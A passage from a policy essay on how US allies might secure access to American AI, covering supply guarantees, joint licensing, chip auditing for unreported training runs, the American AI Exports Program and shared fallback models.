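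Neither tool protects an ally from being cut off. Woodward and Rogoyski propose that dependent states negotiate guarantees like those for energy supplies, with published criteria, consultation before any restriction and compensation if the producer breaks them. Notice would help even without compensation. If six months' warning let the imaginary country move enough work to cut its loss from $10 billion to $4 billion, it would need a fallback only if p exceeded 12.5 per cent. But Washington would surely demand an exception for emergencies, and would probably have called June an emergency. A guarantee might let Washington suspend access immediately for, say, two weeks, then require it to give reasons or restore access.

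Joint licensing would go further by giving allies a say in the decision. Omran Sharaf, the UAE's assistant foreign minister for advanced technology, told Axios that trusted partners should apply similar standards together, "rather than having something that gets imposed". During the Cold War, members of COCOM had to agree before one of them could sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, coordinates lists of dual-use goods but lets each member decide its own licences. A joint body for AI would close gaps between national rules, but it would be slow. The United States has shown no sign of wanting to let countries such as France or South Korea delay decisions about American products, as a joint body would require.

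An ally might find shared safety standards easier to accept. In Belfield's scheme, national regulators would ask developers for a risk assessment before a frontier training run, and auditors would look for secret runs. An auditor could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that didn't respond in time might be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor would learn that the chip was busy, but not what it was computing.

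This is still conditional access, but any country can read the condition and meet it. For the condition to be fair, it would have to apply to American companies too. Belfield cites a five-level scale of security for model weights, and in September 2024 he judged that no company had reached the third level, which is meant to stop criminal gangs. If Washington had demanded that level from a Korean developer then, it would have been setting a standard that no American company had met.

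Export promotion has advanced furthest. Trump ordered the American AI Exports Program in July 2025, and companies had submitted 78 applications by the end of June 2026 (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia, including one led by Salesforce. American diplomats will offer the consortia's packages to foreign buyers from a "menu", and the chosen packages get faster export reviews and help with federal financing (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). The programme's name now includes "SI", for "Super Intelligence". A further phase, for companies that want to sell only part of a package, was due to open on 30 November.

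Each package must cover everything from hardware to applications. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* explains that a package meets the American-content test if at least 51 per cent of its hardware, by value, comes from the United States. Foreign companies can take part unless they have ties to a country such as China. An allied developer such as Mistral could therefore supply a model for a package that runs on American servers, which would bring it new customers and tie it more closely to American hardware.

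The export programme's stated aim is for the world's AI infrastructure to use American "technology, standards, and values", as an International Trade Administration official put it. According to the theory of coercion, subsidised exports are one way for a hegemon to build power, even if the people running the programme only want sales. Buyers seem to understand this. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) warns that the programme's success may depend on whether it can satisfy buyers' demands for control over their own AI. Including a guarantee of access in each package would be an easy way to start, since the buyer and the US government are already negotiating.

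Allies could also share the cost of a fallback, but they would save little on servers, because a cut-off could hit all of them at once and each would need its own share. Suppose that of the $300 million a year, $200 million pays for servers and $100 million for adapting, testing and maintaining the model. Ten countries could split only the second part, so each would pay $210 million, and the threshold above which the fallback is worth buying would fall from 5 per cent to 3.5 per cent. The EU's planned gigafactories would spread the cost of hardware in a similar way, though they will still need imported chips.

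Belfield's most ambitious idea is a frontier project that the United States and its allies would run with private companies. It would start as a pilot, expand if that went well and eventually absorb competing projects. Allies would get access to advanced chips and a share in the work, while frontier models would be trained in a few secure facilities. He says the case for his proposals would be much weaker if better algorithms greatly reduced the need for computing power, and a sixfold efficiency gain every year does reduce it greatly. The United States would still lead the project, so allies would need voting rights or their own copies of the weights to be sure of keeping what they had paid for.
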